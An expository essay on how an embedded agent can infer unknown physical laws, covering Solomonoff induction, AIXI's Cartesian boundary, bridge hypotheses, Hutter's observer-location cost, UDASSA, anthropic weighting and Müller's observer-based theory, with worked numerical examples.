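# How an agent inside a world can reason about unknown or different physical laws

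## What changes when the reasoner is part of the world whose laws it seeks?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models. Examples include a physicist, a robot, and a program running on a computer. The physical laws of a world are the rule that determines how its states follow one another, or gives the probabilities. An embedded agent does not start out knowing this rule and has to infer it from observations. The rule governs everything the agent does, including making those observations and drawing inferences from them.

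Ideal inference has a well-developed mathematical theory. Ray Solomonoff founded it in the 1960s, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to agents that act as well as predict. Both placed the reasoner outside the world it predicts. Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner can treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. Much of the work on it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. The problem has been only partly solved.

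### A program in a row of cells

A very simple world might be a long row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all change at once at every tick of a clock. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, from 000 to 111, so the law of this world is a table with eight entries, each 0 or 1. That makes 2^8 = 256 possible laws.

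A program somewhere in the row, which is a pattern of cells whose changes amount to a computation, has to find out which of the 256 tables is in force. Its sensor reads three adjacent cells at every tick. Suppose it reads 110, and one tick later the middle cell is 1. This rules out the half of the tables that turn 110 into 0, leaving 128. Each new pattern halves the list again, so only one table is left once all eight patterns have appeared.

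This is Bayesian inference in about its plainest form. Each table is a hypothesis, meaning something that gives a probability for the next observation (here, the next value of the middle cell) in the light of the earlier ones. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before any readings, 1/256 for each table if the program has no reason to favour one. The posterior is its probability afterwards, and Bayes' theorem connects the two:

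$$P(H\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(x\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

P(x|H) is the probability that hypothesis H gives to the readings x. The tables are deterministic, so this probability is 1 for a table that fits the readings and 0 for one that doesn't. The reading above therefore raises the probability of each remaining table from 1/256 to 1/128. If the laws were partly random, such as one that turned 110 into 1 nine times out of ten, hypotheses would gain and lose probability gradually.

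Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the evidence. The true law therefore has to be on the list from the beginning, an assumption usually called realizability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines it as the true environment having at least some probability in the prior. This assumption can easily fail for the program in the row. If the law depends on five cells rather than three, there are 2^32 possible tables, about 4.3 billion, and the program's list contains almost none of them. The program may then see 110 turn into 1 and later see 110 turn into 0. No table on its list allows both, so Bayes' theorem gives zero divided by zero.

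Solomonoff's theory replaces the short list with an enormous one, but the program in the example still watches the row as if from outside, even though its sensor and memory are cells in that row.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff took all computer programs as his hypotheses. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) presents the method as a turn-based game, roughly as follows.

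1. An environment is any program that writes bits one after another on an output tape and never goes back to change them. (Strictly it is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.)
2. Fix a universal machine, which is a machine that can run every program, and give each program the weight 2^−length, where length is its number of bits on that machine.
3. When a bit arrives, remove every program that wrote a different bit in that place, or that stopped before reaching it.
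4. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that write 1 next.

The weighting in step 2 is the universal prior. Soares motivates it by counting the 2^N strings of N bits, which means that any particular long program must get less weight than a particular short one. Rathmanner and Hutter instead imagine feeding a universal machine coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out a given program of N bits is 2^−N. For the weights to add up to no more than 1, no program may be the beginning of another. Because some programs stop, or run forever without writing anything more, the probabilities for "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" can add up to less than 1. A probability assignment with such a shortfall is called a semimeasure.

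An example with only three programs shows the arithmetic. Their lengths are unrealistically short to keep the fractions readable. The bits that arrive are 0, 0, 1, 1.

| Program | Length | Writes | Weight | Share at start | After 0, 0 | After 0, 0, 1 | After 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 bits | 000000… | 1/8 | 8/11 | 8/11 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 5 bits | 001001… | 1/32 | 2/11 | 2/11 | 2/3 | 0 |
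| R | 6 bits | 00110011… | 1/64 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/3 | 1 |

All three programs begin with two zeros, so the first two bits change nothing. The predicted probability that the third bit is 1 is then 3/11, the combined share of Q and R. The third bit is 1, which rules out P and leaves Q with twice the share of R. Only R outputs another 1 next, so the predicted probability of a 1 is 1/3. The fourth bit is also 1, which rules out Q and leaves only R.

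Now multiply the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that actually came: 1 × 1 × 3/11 × 1/3 = 1/11. That is exactly R's share at the start, and the agreement is no accident. Write ξ for the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses, ν for any one of them and w for its weight. Then for every sequence x

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

because the left side is a sum of non-negative terms and the right side is one of them. This property is dominance: the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ν gives it.

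Convergence follows from dominance. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if the source is deterministic, the probability that the mixture puts on wrong bits, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. In the example, the sum is 8/11 + 2/3, about 1.39, and the bound is ln 11, about 2.40. Because the sum is finite, the probability of a wrong bit must fall toward zero. Under the universal prior, the bound becomes K ln 2, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence, the length of the shortest program that generates it. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) turns this into a bound on the number of mistakes, which is about 1.4 times the length of p for an infinite sequence generated by a program p. For R, that would be at most eight mistakes in total. Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for sources that involve chance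 and whose probabilities a program can compute.

With the full list of programs, none reaches a posterior of 1, because there are always longer programs that agree with R for a thousand ticks and then do something else. These carry little weight because they need extra bits to specify when to change. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after n confirmations of a simple regularity, the predicted probability of an exception is roughly 2^−K(n), so it rises slightly whenever n is easy to describe.

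A physical law is a claim about every case, and an agent with certain respectable priors cannot come to believe such claims. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a million ravens and a prior that spreads belief evenly over the possible proportions of black ones. After the agent has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, the probability that every raven is black is still only 0.1 per cent. The universal prior does better because it gives positive weight to the hypothesis "all black", which has a short description. The posterior probability of that hypothesis tends to 1 as long as no counterexample turns up.

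A Solomonoff-style reasoner's predictions are never worse than those of any given computable predictor by more than a fixed amount. This property, called dominance, holds whether or not the true world is on the reasoner's list of hypotheses, so Demski and Garrabrant warn against the common remark that such reasoners assume a computable world. Known guarantees about good actions, however, do require the true world to be on the list, a condition called realizability.

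The theory has one free parameter, the universal machine, and choosing a different one changes all program lengths by up to some constant. Leike remarks that even terrible choices succeed in the long run, but that is little help over a short run if the constant is large. A real agent also has to approximate the infinite sum, because no program can compute it exactly, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a very close approximation can still do badly. The construction takes a history to which the ideal mixture assigns extremely low probability and changes the predictions along that history only. The change is tiny when averaged over histories using the mixture's probabilities. But in the deterministic world that produces exactly this history, the agent uses every altered prediction, and each one adds 1/2 to the squared error. The total can grow exponentially with the Kolmogorov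 complexity of the world. This worst case occurs for infinitely many worlds, but it does not mean that a typical approximation fails.

### AIXI and the Cartesian boundary

Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, concludes from Solomonoff's convergence result that the problem of the unknown environment "is hence solved" for everything of an inductive type. His own contribution, AIXI, adds action. At each step the agent sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward, and it plans for the highest total reward it can expect. Demski and Garrabrant give the whole agent in one formula:

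$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the universal machine, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to a_m with exactly these observations o and rewards r. This is the universal prior again, but over programs that take actions as input. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step k to the last step the agent considers, m. The alternating sums and maxima are worked out backwards from m. At each step, the sum covers every observation and reward that might follow an action, and the maximum selects the best action.

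The cut-off at m can lead AIXI to choose actions that lose points overall. Soares imagines a button that deducts 1 point when pressed, adds 10 points just inside the agent's horizon, and deducts 100 on the step after that. AIXI keeps pressing the button, losing 91 points each time, because it ignores the deduction beyond its horizon.

He treats that as a quibble. His serious objection, which Demski and Garrabrant share, is that the expression U(q, a₁…a_m) treats the world as a function that takes the agent's actions as input but does not compute the agent itself. The assumed line between agent and environment, crossed only by observations and actions, is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Bensinger's essay *The Problem with AIXI* stresses that real agents are part of their environment, which affects them in ways they do not see, and that they affect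 their surroundings and themselves without meaning to. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who learns about the game only from the screen, changes it only with the controller, and never has to think about their own brain.

Despite this boundary, AIXI can learn the effects of any computable damage to its sensors or motors. If a blow to a robot's casing swaps its left and right arms from then on, for example, the result is just one more program that maps actions to observations. But the formula cannot represent a change to the maximising and summing.

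Such changes are normal for the program in the row of cells, because its working memory is made of cells and the law that acts on them also acts on its reasoning. The row is longer than the program, so the program cannot store a full description of the row, let alone one for each possible law. A long enough row may also contain the same pattern twice, which makes it unclear which sensor belongs to the program. Thinking has physical effects as well. Soares describes a game in which an agent that computes too hard heats up and destroys its prize. AIXI avoids all of these problems because it is uncomputable while its environments are computable, which in Demski and Garrabrant's phrase makes it a "more powerful sort of stuff" than the world. They object that AIXI is the ideal solution to a different problem, not that nobody can run it, since an ideal need not be runnable to be instructive.

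### Three open questions

What would the right problem look like? Solomonoff's version comes down to one line in Soares's notation, which scores a predictor A:

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M\in T}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

T is the set of all Turing machines, ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits, and S_M(A) is the sum, over all turns, of the logarithm of the probability that A gave to the bit M wrote. Soares asks what should replace each of the three ingredients once A is inside M, and leaves all three questions open.

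T is the set of worlds that count as possible. Scoring an algorithm against all computable worlds would be strange, because almost none of them contain the algorithm. In the row, the table that turns every pattern into 0 erases any program within one tick, and the table that leaves every cell unchanged prevents any program from taking a step, so neither can be the law of a world that contains a reasoner. One could restrict T to worlds that embed the algorithm, but that requires a definition of "embed", and Soares reports that intuitions about it have been hard to formalise.

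T must also contain the actual world. Soares observes that the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, seems computable to any finite precision, and that the world seemed Newtonian to scientists of past centuries. A learner meant to go beyond its designers' science should not assume that present-day physics is correct. This is only a mild objection to Solomonoff's choice, which already includes Newton's mechanics, the Standard Model (to any finite precision) and every successor that a computer could simulate. The objection is stronger if the true laws are not computable, or if the world is not something that produces a sequence.

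The score S_M(A) is poorly suited to an embedded agent because it assumes a fixed stream of bits to predict. An embedded agent can build a new sensor, which gives it more to predict and more to get wrong. It can also rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict. Solomonoff's set-up does not settle whether either action should raise the agent's score, because his predictor can do neither. The set-up also does not cover a world that acts on the agent's internals or shifts the boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

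That leaves the weights 2^−⟨M⟩. Soares wants to keep a bias towards simplicity, but length in bits is a property of programs, and "possible realities" may not be programs. Some of the difficulty appears even in the row of cells. All 256 tables are eight bits long when written out in full, so none is simpler than another by that measure. But in a language with a word for "majority", the table that gives each cell the most common of the three values it depends on has a very short description.

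Soares expects any answers to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable, like Solomonoff's, but wants to use them as a standard for judging practical reasoners. Shrinking a Solomonoff inductor to fit inside the world would not solve the problem, because it would give zero probability to its own existence. Soares also considers Orseau and Ring's 2012 account of agents embedded in space and time. He thinks it does little to explain induction, because someone must first supply a distribution that already contains our beliefs about the environment.

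### The subproblems of naturalized induction

Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, describes the goal as an algorithm that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. He lists five subproblems:

- finding where Solomonoff induction and approximations to AIXI break down. The stock case is the anvil problem, in which an agent without any hypothesis about its own computation ending sees no special harm in dropping an anvil on its hardware;
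- choosing the form that hypotheses take, whether programs, automata like the row of cells, or the structures that logicians use to interpret axioms;
- expressivity, or how wide a range of worlds the hypotheses should cover;
- finding sensible priors for bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states of the world correspond to which observations of the agent;
- anthropics, which asks how the reasoner should take account of the fact that it exists, perhaps in several copies.

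Unknown physics enters most directly through expressivity. Bensinger's examples are time travel, unusual mathematical structures and hypercomputation (physical processes that compute what no Turing machine can). Time travel is hard to reconcile with the idea of states that follow one another, though a program could in principle work out a consistent history and then print it. Hypercomputation is harder to accommodate because, by definition, no program on Solomonoff's list can perform it.

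Bensinger asks for an upper limit on the range of hypotheses as well as a lower one, partly for a mathematical reason. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that positive weights can have a finite sum only if there are countably many of them, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a constant of nature can be any real number, it has too many possible values to number this way. Any prior therefore gives most of those exact values probability zero, and no observation can change that, although the prior can still give positive weight to values as close to them as one likes.

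## How does a theory of physics predict what the agent will observe?

The program in the row of cells was given which three cells its sensor was reading and the fact that a reading of 1 meant a cell in state 1. A real agent lacks this information. Without it, even the correct table predicts no readings, because the table only determines how the row changes.

This also limits what the program can learn. Suppose we swap 0 and 1 throughout any of the 256 tables, so that an entry turning 110 into 1 becomes an entry turning 001 into 0. If we also swap them in the starting row and give the program a sensor that reports 1 for a cell in state 0 and 0 for a cell in state 1, the readings stay the same. The swap leaves 16 tables unchanged but turns each of the other 240 into a different law. A program that doesn't know how its sensor works can never tell the two laws apart by its readings.

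An agent that reasons about physical laws also needs a bridge hypothesis, which is a hypothesis about how the state of the world determines what the agent observes. This is easy to overlook in Solomonoff induction because its programs print observations directly. If a program works by simulating a world, its code must also convert the state of that world into observations, but nothing identifies which part of the code does this.

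### Cai and the coloured tiles

Bensinger explains bridge hypotheses with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees a stream of cyan, yellow and magenta. So far the colours have been CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY, and Cai wants to predict the next four. It supposes that the world is a closed three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, black or grey, and that a tile's next state depends on its non-diagonal neighbours. Cai thinks it is the black tile in the centre. Since that tile has four such neighbours and the colours seem to come in fours, Cai guesses that each group represents the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

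Cai still has to guess which colour goes with which kind of tile. On Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, so the first group of colours comes from a black tile to the south, white tiles to the west and north, and a grey tile to the east. Hypothesis B uses the same mapping, except that grey tiles to the north look some other colour. B can therefore have grey tiles where A has white or black ones, and a much simpler rule explains how the tiles change in this arrangement. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but they disagree about the tiles and so about what Cai will see later.

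One way to choose between hypotheses is to add up the bits needed to write down each part. The figures are only illustrative. There are six ways to pair three kinds of tile with three colours, so specifying the pairing takes log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, and one more bit can record whether there is an exception. Specifying the exception takes another 4.6 bits, because there are 24 combinations of three kinds of tile, four directions and two remaining colours. The numbers for the physics are invented, and cover both the rule and the starting arrangement. The third row of the table is a deliberately bad hypothesis, in which every tile stays white forever and the bridge is just a list of the colours Cai has seen, which takes 6.3 bits for every four colours.

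| Hypothesis | Physics | Bridge after 4 groups | Total after 4 groups | Total after 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.0 | 3.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| B | 22.0 | 8.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Blank world | 2.0 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 40.0 |

With weights of 2^−length, B's 3.4-bit advantage makes it about 11 times as probable as A. B's exception makes it more probable than A only if the exception shortens the physics by more than 4.6 bits. If it saved 3 bits instead of 8, A would be three times as probable as B.

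After four groups, the blank world needs the fewest bits of the three, which is reasonable because sixteen colours are little evidence for any law. By the sixth group it needs more bits than either A or B, assuming that at least one of them still fits. But if Cai penalised only the physics, the blank world would always rank first, at 2 bits, and it would never predict anything, because its list can continue with any of the 81 possible groups. Bensinger's example of this mistake is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience.

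Penalising only the bridge is just as bad. Cai could then believe in a world made of coloured patches, with a "law" that lists them in order. The bridge would be very short, because Cai would see the patches exactly as they are. In both cases, the record of past observations ends up in the part that isn't penalised.

Bensinger objects that to build the right bridge hypothesis into an agent, its designers would have to be certain about physics and about the agent's hardware, and the hardware may change. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger (2014) also describes an agent that expands its visual system onto new hardware and has experiences that no earlier bridge hypothesis covered. A complete bridge hypothesis would also specify which physical states correspond to no experience, which matters for an agent that can break.

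Bridges can also connect the agent's internal data to its own machinery. An agent that can sense how much memory it is using learns that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. If it puts itself under a microscope and finds transistors with positive and negative voltages, it still has to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1. Cai has more to work out, because a single black tile is far too simple to carry out Cai's computations. Either the computations happen outside the grid or the world is more complicated than Cai supposes.

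### The cost of finding oneself

A law and a colour mapping still don't specify where the agent is. If a world has N possible positions for it, all equally easy to describe, then specifying one takes log₂ N bits. That is 1 bit for two positions and about 20 bits for a million. Doubling the number of positions adds only one bit, so locating the agent takes few bits even in a large world.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, builds this cost into the choice between physical theories. His theories have two parts, both programs. The first, q, generates the whole history of a universe as a string of bits, and the second, s, reads that string and extracts one observer's record from it. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest

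$$\mathrm{Length}(q)+\mathrm{Length}(s)$$

and runs it further to get predictions. The program s contains the observer's position and also its powers of perception, so it combines the bridge hypothesis with the location.

Hutter estimates that locating a human observer takes 111 bits. He guesses that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so giving the Sun's place in a list of them ordered by age takes 75 bits. Picking out Earth from eight planets takes another 3 bits, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes 33. He also guesses that a program simulating the Standard Model with gravity would need around 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that if well compressed. Even against the lower figure, 111 bits is less than 1 per cent. He concludes that astronomers were right to accept ever larger worlds in which people occupy no special place, since the gain in predictive power far outweighed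 the extra bits needed to locate the observer. The estimate leaves out the bits a program would need to recognise stars and people among simulated particles before counting them. Coordinates in space and time would avoid the counting, and Hutter expects them to take more bits but still very few. The program would still have to turn the particles at that spot into a record of observations.

The choice between the geocentric and heliocentric models resembles the choice between A and B. Astronomical tables record the sky as seen from Earth, so the geocentric model needs only a simple s, while the heliocentric model needs one that converts coordinates. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric model is better only when its simpler q saves more bits than the conversion adds. The geocentric model actually fits less well, and Hutter adds a penalty for the bits it gets wrong. For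 a theory that involves chance, the penalty is |log₂ P(o)| bits, where P(o) is the probability the theory gave to the observations o. A fair-coin theory is very short, but its penalty is one bit for every toss.

The score is most useful against theories that are too simple. A very short program can write the natural numbers in binary one after another without gaps (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The string it produces contains every finite string, including a complete description of the visible universe. If only q counted, this program would beat any serious theory of physics. But someone who doesn't know where they are in the string can't use it to predict anything, and Hutter points out that specifying the place amounts to writing out the whole description of the universe. He calls this "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything". Like Cai's blank world, it fails because all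 the information is in s.

A program that runs every possible program is less extreme. To locate themselves in its output, observers have to specify the program that generates their own universe, which physicists were already looking for. Hutter shows that the combined length of the all-inclusive theory and the observer's location is longer than that of an ordinary theory by a constant, so the all-inclusive theory is always nearly as good but has no advantage.

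### UDASSA

Hutter's rule selects a single best pair, but an agent could also keep all the pairs and weight them. This is roughly what UDASSA does. The name combines "universal distribution", another name for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed it on his mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it, while Hal Finney and Paul Christiano developed it in short essays. It assigns probabilities to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. The weight of an observer-moment x is

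$$W(x)=\sum_{(q,s)\,:\,s\text{ extracts }x\text{ from the world of }q}2^{-(\ell(q)+\ell(s))}$$

where ℓ is length in bits. An agent should expect to find itself in a given observer-moment in proportion to this weight.

Hutter explains why a program's weight should halve with every extra bit, and his derivation doesn't start from a preference for simplicity. Suppose that an observer is equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to L bits long, and that the shortest program matching its observations has l bits. Adding unread bits to the end of that program doesn't change its output, and there are about 2^(L−l) ways to add them. The program therefore gets roughly 2^−l of the total probability, and a program one bit shorter would get twice as much. Hutter assumes that the world is computable and, for simplicity, that the observer sees the entire universe. He also counts programs in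 one particular language.

Oddly, UDASSA can give identical observers very different weights. Suppose a million copies of one person sit in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and the shortest way to pick out a copy is to give its room number in binary. Room 1 takes one bit and room 1,000,000 takes twenty. Leaving aside the bits that mark where the number ends, the copy in room 1 gets about half a million times as much weight as the copy in room 1,000,000, although the two differ only in their room numbers.

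For example, with only rooms 1 and 2, written 1 and 10 in binary, the copy in room 1 gets two thirds of the weight. If both copies are offered a bet that pays $40 in room 1 and costs $60 in room 2, a copy that cares only about itself expects to gain about $7 and accepts, but together the copies lose $20 every time.

Defenders can reply that the shortest description of a person surely doesn't use room numbers, and that someone who doesn't know what it does use might as well treat the copies equally. That is sensible, but then UDASSA contributes nothing to the answer in the example. A better reply is that probability can't be spread equally over infinitely many numbered rooms, because the total would be either zero or infinite. In an infinite world, any theory that gives each copy a definite probability must therefore favour some over others.

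UDASSA's supporters usually assume that the shortest programs for an experience have two separate parts, one that describes a world and one that locates the observer in it. No one has proved this, and a shorter program might use the same bits for both. It is also unclear why the second part should pick out a brain, since a quark is much easier to describe in the language of physics.

### The xerographic distribution

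Cosmologists make a similar separation for a different reason. In a large enough universe, everything an observer has seen and remembers may also occur elsewhere. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, argue that a theory T of such a universe's dynamics and quantum state can't by itself predict what an observer will see next. One must also assume a probability distribution ξ, called the xerographic distribution, over the copies of the observer. They stress that T can't supply ξ even in principle, because nothing in T determines which copy is "us".

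Suppose the theory T implies that there are ten copies of an agent's present data, and that nine of them will read 1 next and the tenth will read 0. The predicted probability of a 1 is 0.9 if the distribution ξ weights the copies equally, and 0 if ξ puts all its weight on the tenth copy. Now suppose an agent is certain of T, gives these two distributions even odds, and then reads a 0. The odds become 10 to 1 in favor of the second distribution. An agent less certain of T could instead lower its confidence in T, because the prediction came from T and ξ together. Srednicki and Hartle therefore want both T and ξ to compete with alternatives, and neither to get probability 1.

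Many cosmologists instead assume that we are typical observers. This assumption runs into a problem with Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance from thermal fluctuations, have false memories, and soon dissolve. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) notes that the problem arises even without a multiverse, because the standard cosmological model has an endless future in which such observers would vastly outnumber ordinary ones. The usual response is to reject any cosmology with this result. Srednicki and Hartle would change ξ instead. They argue that if the universe is full of deluded observers, we have to assume that we are atypical in order to do science at all.

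*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that an agent without any inductive bias must conclude that it is probably a Boltzmann brain even if the universe contains none, so the number of Boltzmann brains in a cosmology is no reason to reject it. The paper seems right at least that the problem comes from the rule that gives all copies of the agent equal weight.

Weighting by description length is one such bias, and it gives a very different result. In a universe of random noise with N places, each place takes log₂ N bits to specify and so has weight 1/N. A record n bits long appears by chance in about N/2ⁿ of these places, which gives them a combined weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, however large N is. Chance copies of a long memory therefore have almost no weight compared with an ordinary observer that a program can locate in far fewer than n bits. This result depends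 on measuring simplicity in bits, and so on the choice of language.

### Which language measures simplicity?

Program lengths in two languages can differ by a constant, which is the length of an interpreter that lets one language run programs written in the other. Hutter considers such details mostly harmless.

The differences between languages would matter to Cai. In a language with a one-bit code for the exception about grey tiles to the north, B gains 3.6 bits without any new evidence. A language with a short word for A's rule might favor A instead. One could even design a language in which the shortest program consistent with everything someone has seen predicts that their desk is about to turn into an elephant.

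Observations eventually overcome such a bias, but it may take a great many of them. If the interpreters needed in each direction are 1,000 bits long, two agents' starting odds between a pair of hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to 2^2000. A person takes in far more than 2,000 bits in a lifetime, but only observations to which the two hypotheses assign different probabilities can change the odds.

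Evidence can't distinguish between hypotheses that agree on every observation. The swapped tables in the row of cells are one example. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton invented by John Conway, is a more troubling one because its simple rules can support any computation, including a simulation of our physics. In some languages, the shortest program for a person's observations might run the Game of Life until such a simulation appears and then extract the observations from it. A person who relied on that program would predict every observation correctly but be wrong about the fundamental laws.

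Allowing only simple languages already requires a measure of simplicity. Choosing a language in which known physics has a short description counts the same evidence twice, once in the prior and again in the updating. Sufficiently long programs must be improbable in every language because there are so many of them. This gives little guidance, because a prior could still favour longer programs over shorter ones up to a length of a trillion bits.

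The language probably matters little when hypotheses soon make different predictions, but it may entirely determine which one the agent favors when they concern what lies beneath all observation.

### What counts as an observation?

Hutter assumes that an observer's experience is a single sequence of bits that grows with time. He suggests thinking of a video camera, or of the signals in a person's optic nerve. Even for a camera, the sequence could come from the light at the lens, the signal in the cable or the file in memory. If the cable drops some frames, the signal and the file differ, and so do the programs s that extract them. Including internal data such as memory use changes the sequence again.

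Theories that sample from a population of observers face a harder version of this question because they must decide what belongs to the population. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* gives some awkward candidates, including a Python program that prints one of its own variables, two mirrors facing each other, and a particle detector. Hutter avoids this decision by accepting any program s that reproduces the record, whether or not the thing s picks out deserves to be called an observer.

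Hutter still has to choose a record, and his theory gives no rule for choosing one, though it may not need one. Two agents in the same world that keep different records should need different programs s, but if both records are long and varied, much the same q will probably be best for both. The choice of record matters more when the records are short or when the agent can change what it records. Hutter also assumes that there is an objective world behind the record, which the physicist Markus Müller's theory does not assume.

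### Could an agent manage without a bridge?

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* discusses why an agent in a purely physical world would still need a separate kind of belief to connect its experiences with matter, even if it knew itself completely. Bensinger argues that an agent needs something to bring in data and something to hold expectations, and that these do different jobs even when both are made of atoms. Without a connection between them, Cai would collect its colours but never use them.

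He knows of one proposal that might avoid the problem, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Babcock, Slepnev and Dai brought up in discussion. An agent using UDT doesn't revise its probabilities when it observes something. It chooses a policy, a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs, by considering what each policy would lead to across all the worlds in its prior. In one version, the agent has a description of its own program and a set of world programs that don't mark where the agent is. It then tries to prove statements of the form "if my program implements this policy, the world will develop in this way". Doing so may require it to discover that certain transistors in the world behave exactly as its program does. Such proofs let the agent locate itself in the world without assigning probabilities to different bridges.

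Bensinger says he doesn't understand UDT well enough to judge whether this works. One objection is that a program with fixed inputs and outputs brings back the Cartesian boundary. Another is that the proofs need a criterion for when a piece of matter is running a given program. With a sufficiently contrived encoding, one could interpret a rock as running almost any program, and a criterion that rules this out would have to specify much of what a bridge hypothesis specifies. The bridge transform, a later mathematical construction, is an attempt to define such a criterion.

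## Could the agent do without a world and predict its observations directly?

Hutter's theory and UDASSA both assume a world and then use bits to locate the observer in it. But an agent can check a hypothesis only against its own observations, so it might seem simpler to leave out the world and put the prior directly on the observations. Müller's *Law without law* (2019) builds a theory of physics on this idea. It postulates only that universal induction, applied to an observer's present state, determines the probabilities of what that observer will see next.

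The physicist Müller wants a single way to answer the question "What will I see next?" It should work for a photon at a half-silvered mirror, where quantum theory already gives the probabilities. It should also work for a person about to be scanned and simulated on a computer, where a complete physical description of the brain and the computer doesn't seem to settle the answer.

### Observer states and their chances

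An observer state is a finite string of bits containing everything the observer has available at one moment, including memories it isn't conscious of. Müller suggests imagining it as a raw dump of a brain's contents. Every finite string is the state of some conceivable observer, though most of these observers have nothing in common with people or animals. A state changes by gaining one bit, so the state after x is either x0 or x1.

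Müller weights these states by the universal prior. For a universal machine U, the weight of a state x is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U(p) = x* means that U, having read exactly the bits p, has written an output that begins with x. The chance that the next bit is a is then

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Dividing by the sum corrects the semimeasure's shortfall, so the two chances add up to 1. In the earlier example with programs P, Q and R, an observer in state 00 would have a 3/11 chance of moving to 001.

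The arithmetic comes from Solomonoff, but he would treat 3/11 as a degree of belief about some source of bits. Müller treats it as the actual chance and holds that there is no source. He says that an insect walking off the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too stupid to expect one.

The probability of the next bit depends on the universal machine, and one can choose a machine that gives the bit almost any probability. Müller counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, provided the same machine is used throughout, so he doesn't look for the right one. Physicists gave up definite outcomes when they accepted quantum theory, and he thinks they may have to give up definite probabilities too. Under his rule, the theory almost never gives a number for the next observation, and its predictions are about what happens in the long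 run.

### How a world appears

Müller first proves that regularities tend to persist. The result applies to any program that outputs yes or no for a state, provided that a yes can always be followed by another yes. For example, the program might check whether at least 90 per cent of the bits so far are ones. If the output has been yes at every step up to n, the chance of a no at the next step tends to zero as n grows, and the sum of these chances over all n is finite.

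The proof uses dominance. Some program writes an endless string that passes the test at every step, so that string has some positive weight c. The chance that the answer stays yes forever is therefore at least c. This chance is also the product of the chances of a yes at each step, and the product is at least c only if the chances of a no add up to at most ln(1/c).

The theorem also covers contrived regularities, such as "the last bit is 1 until step N and 0 afterwards". The switch takes extra bits to describe, which makes c smaller, so these regularities take longer to stabilize than simple ones.

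His main theorem concerns whole laws. Let μ be any computable probability measure on sequences of bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that makes U produce bits with the probabilities μ. Then

$$P\big\{\,P(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)-\mu(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)\to 0\ \text{ for }b=0,1\,\big\}\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}$$

An observer has a chance of at least 2^−K(μ) of having experiences that follow the law μ ever more closely. This is because, by Solomonoff's convergence result, the universal prior's predictions approach those of μ on a set of sequences that has probability 1 under μ. By dominance, the universal prior gives that set a probability of at least 2^−K(μ).

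Suppose μ has a short program. The machine running it has internal states that change by simple rules, and it occasionally outputs a bit. Müller's example observer, a guinea pig called Alice, can't compute the universal prior, but she can model this machine and use the model to predict her next bit. Müller proposes that the machine's computation is what Alice calls the external world. A "locator function" reads her state out of it, much as Hutter's program s does. If she works backwards through the computation, she finds simpler and simpler states until she reaches its start, which she might call the Big Bang. Many different descriptions of the computation would serve her equally well. On this view, an observer in the row of cells who can't tell a law from its swapped twin isn't missing a fact.

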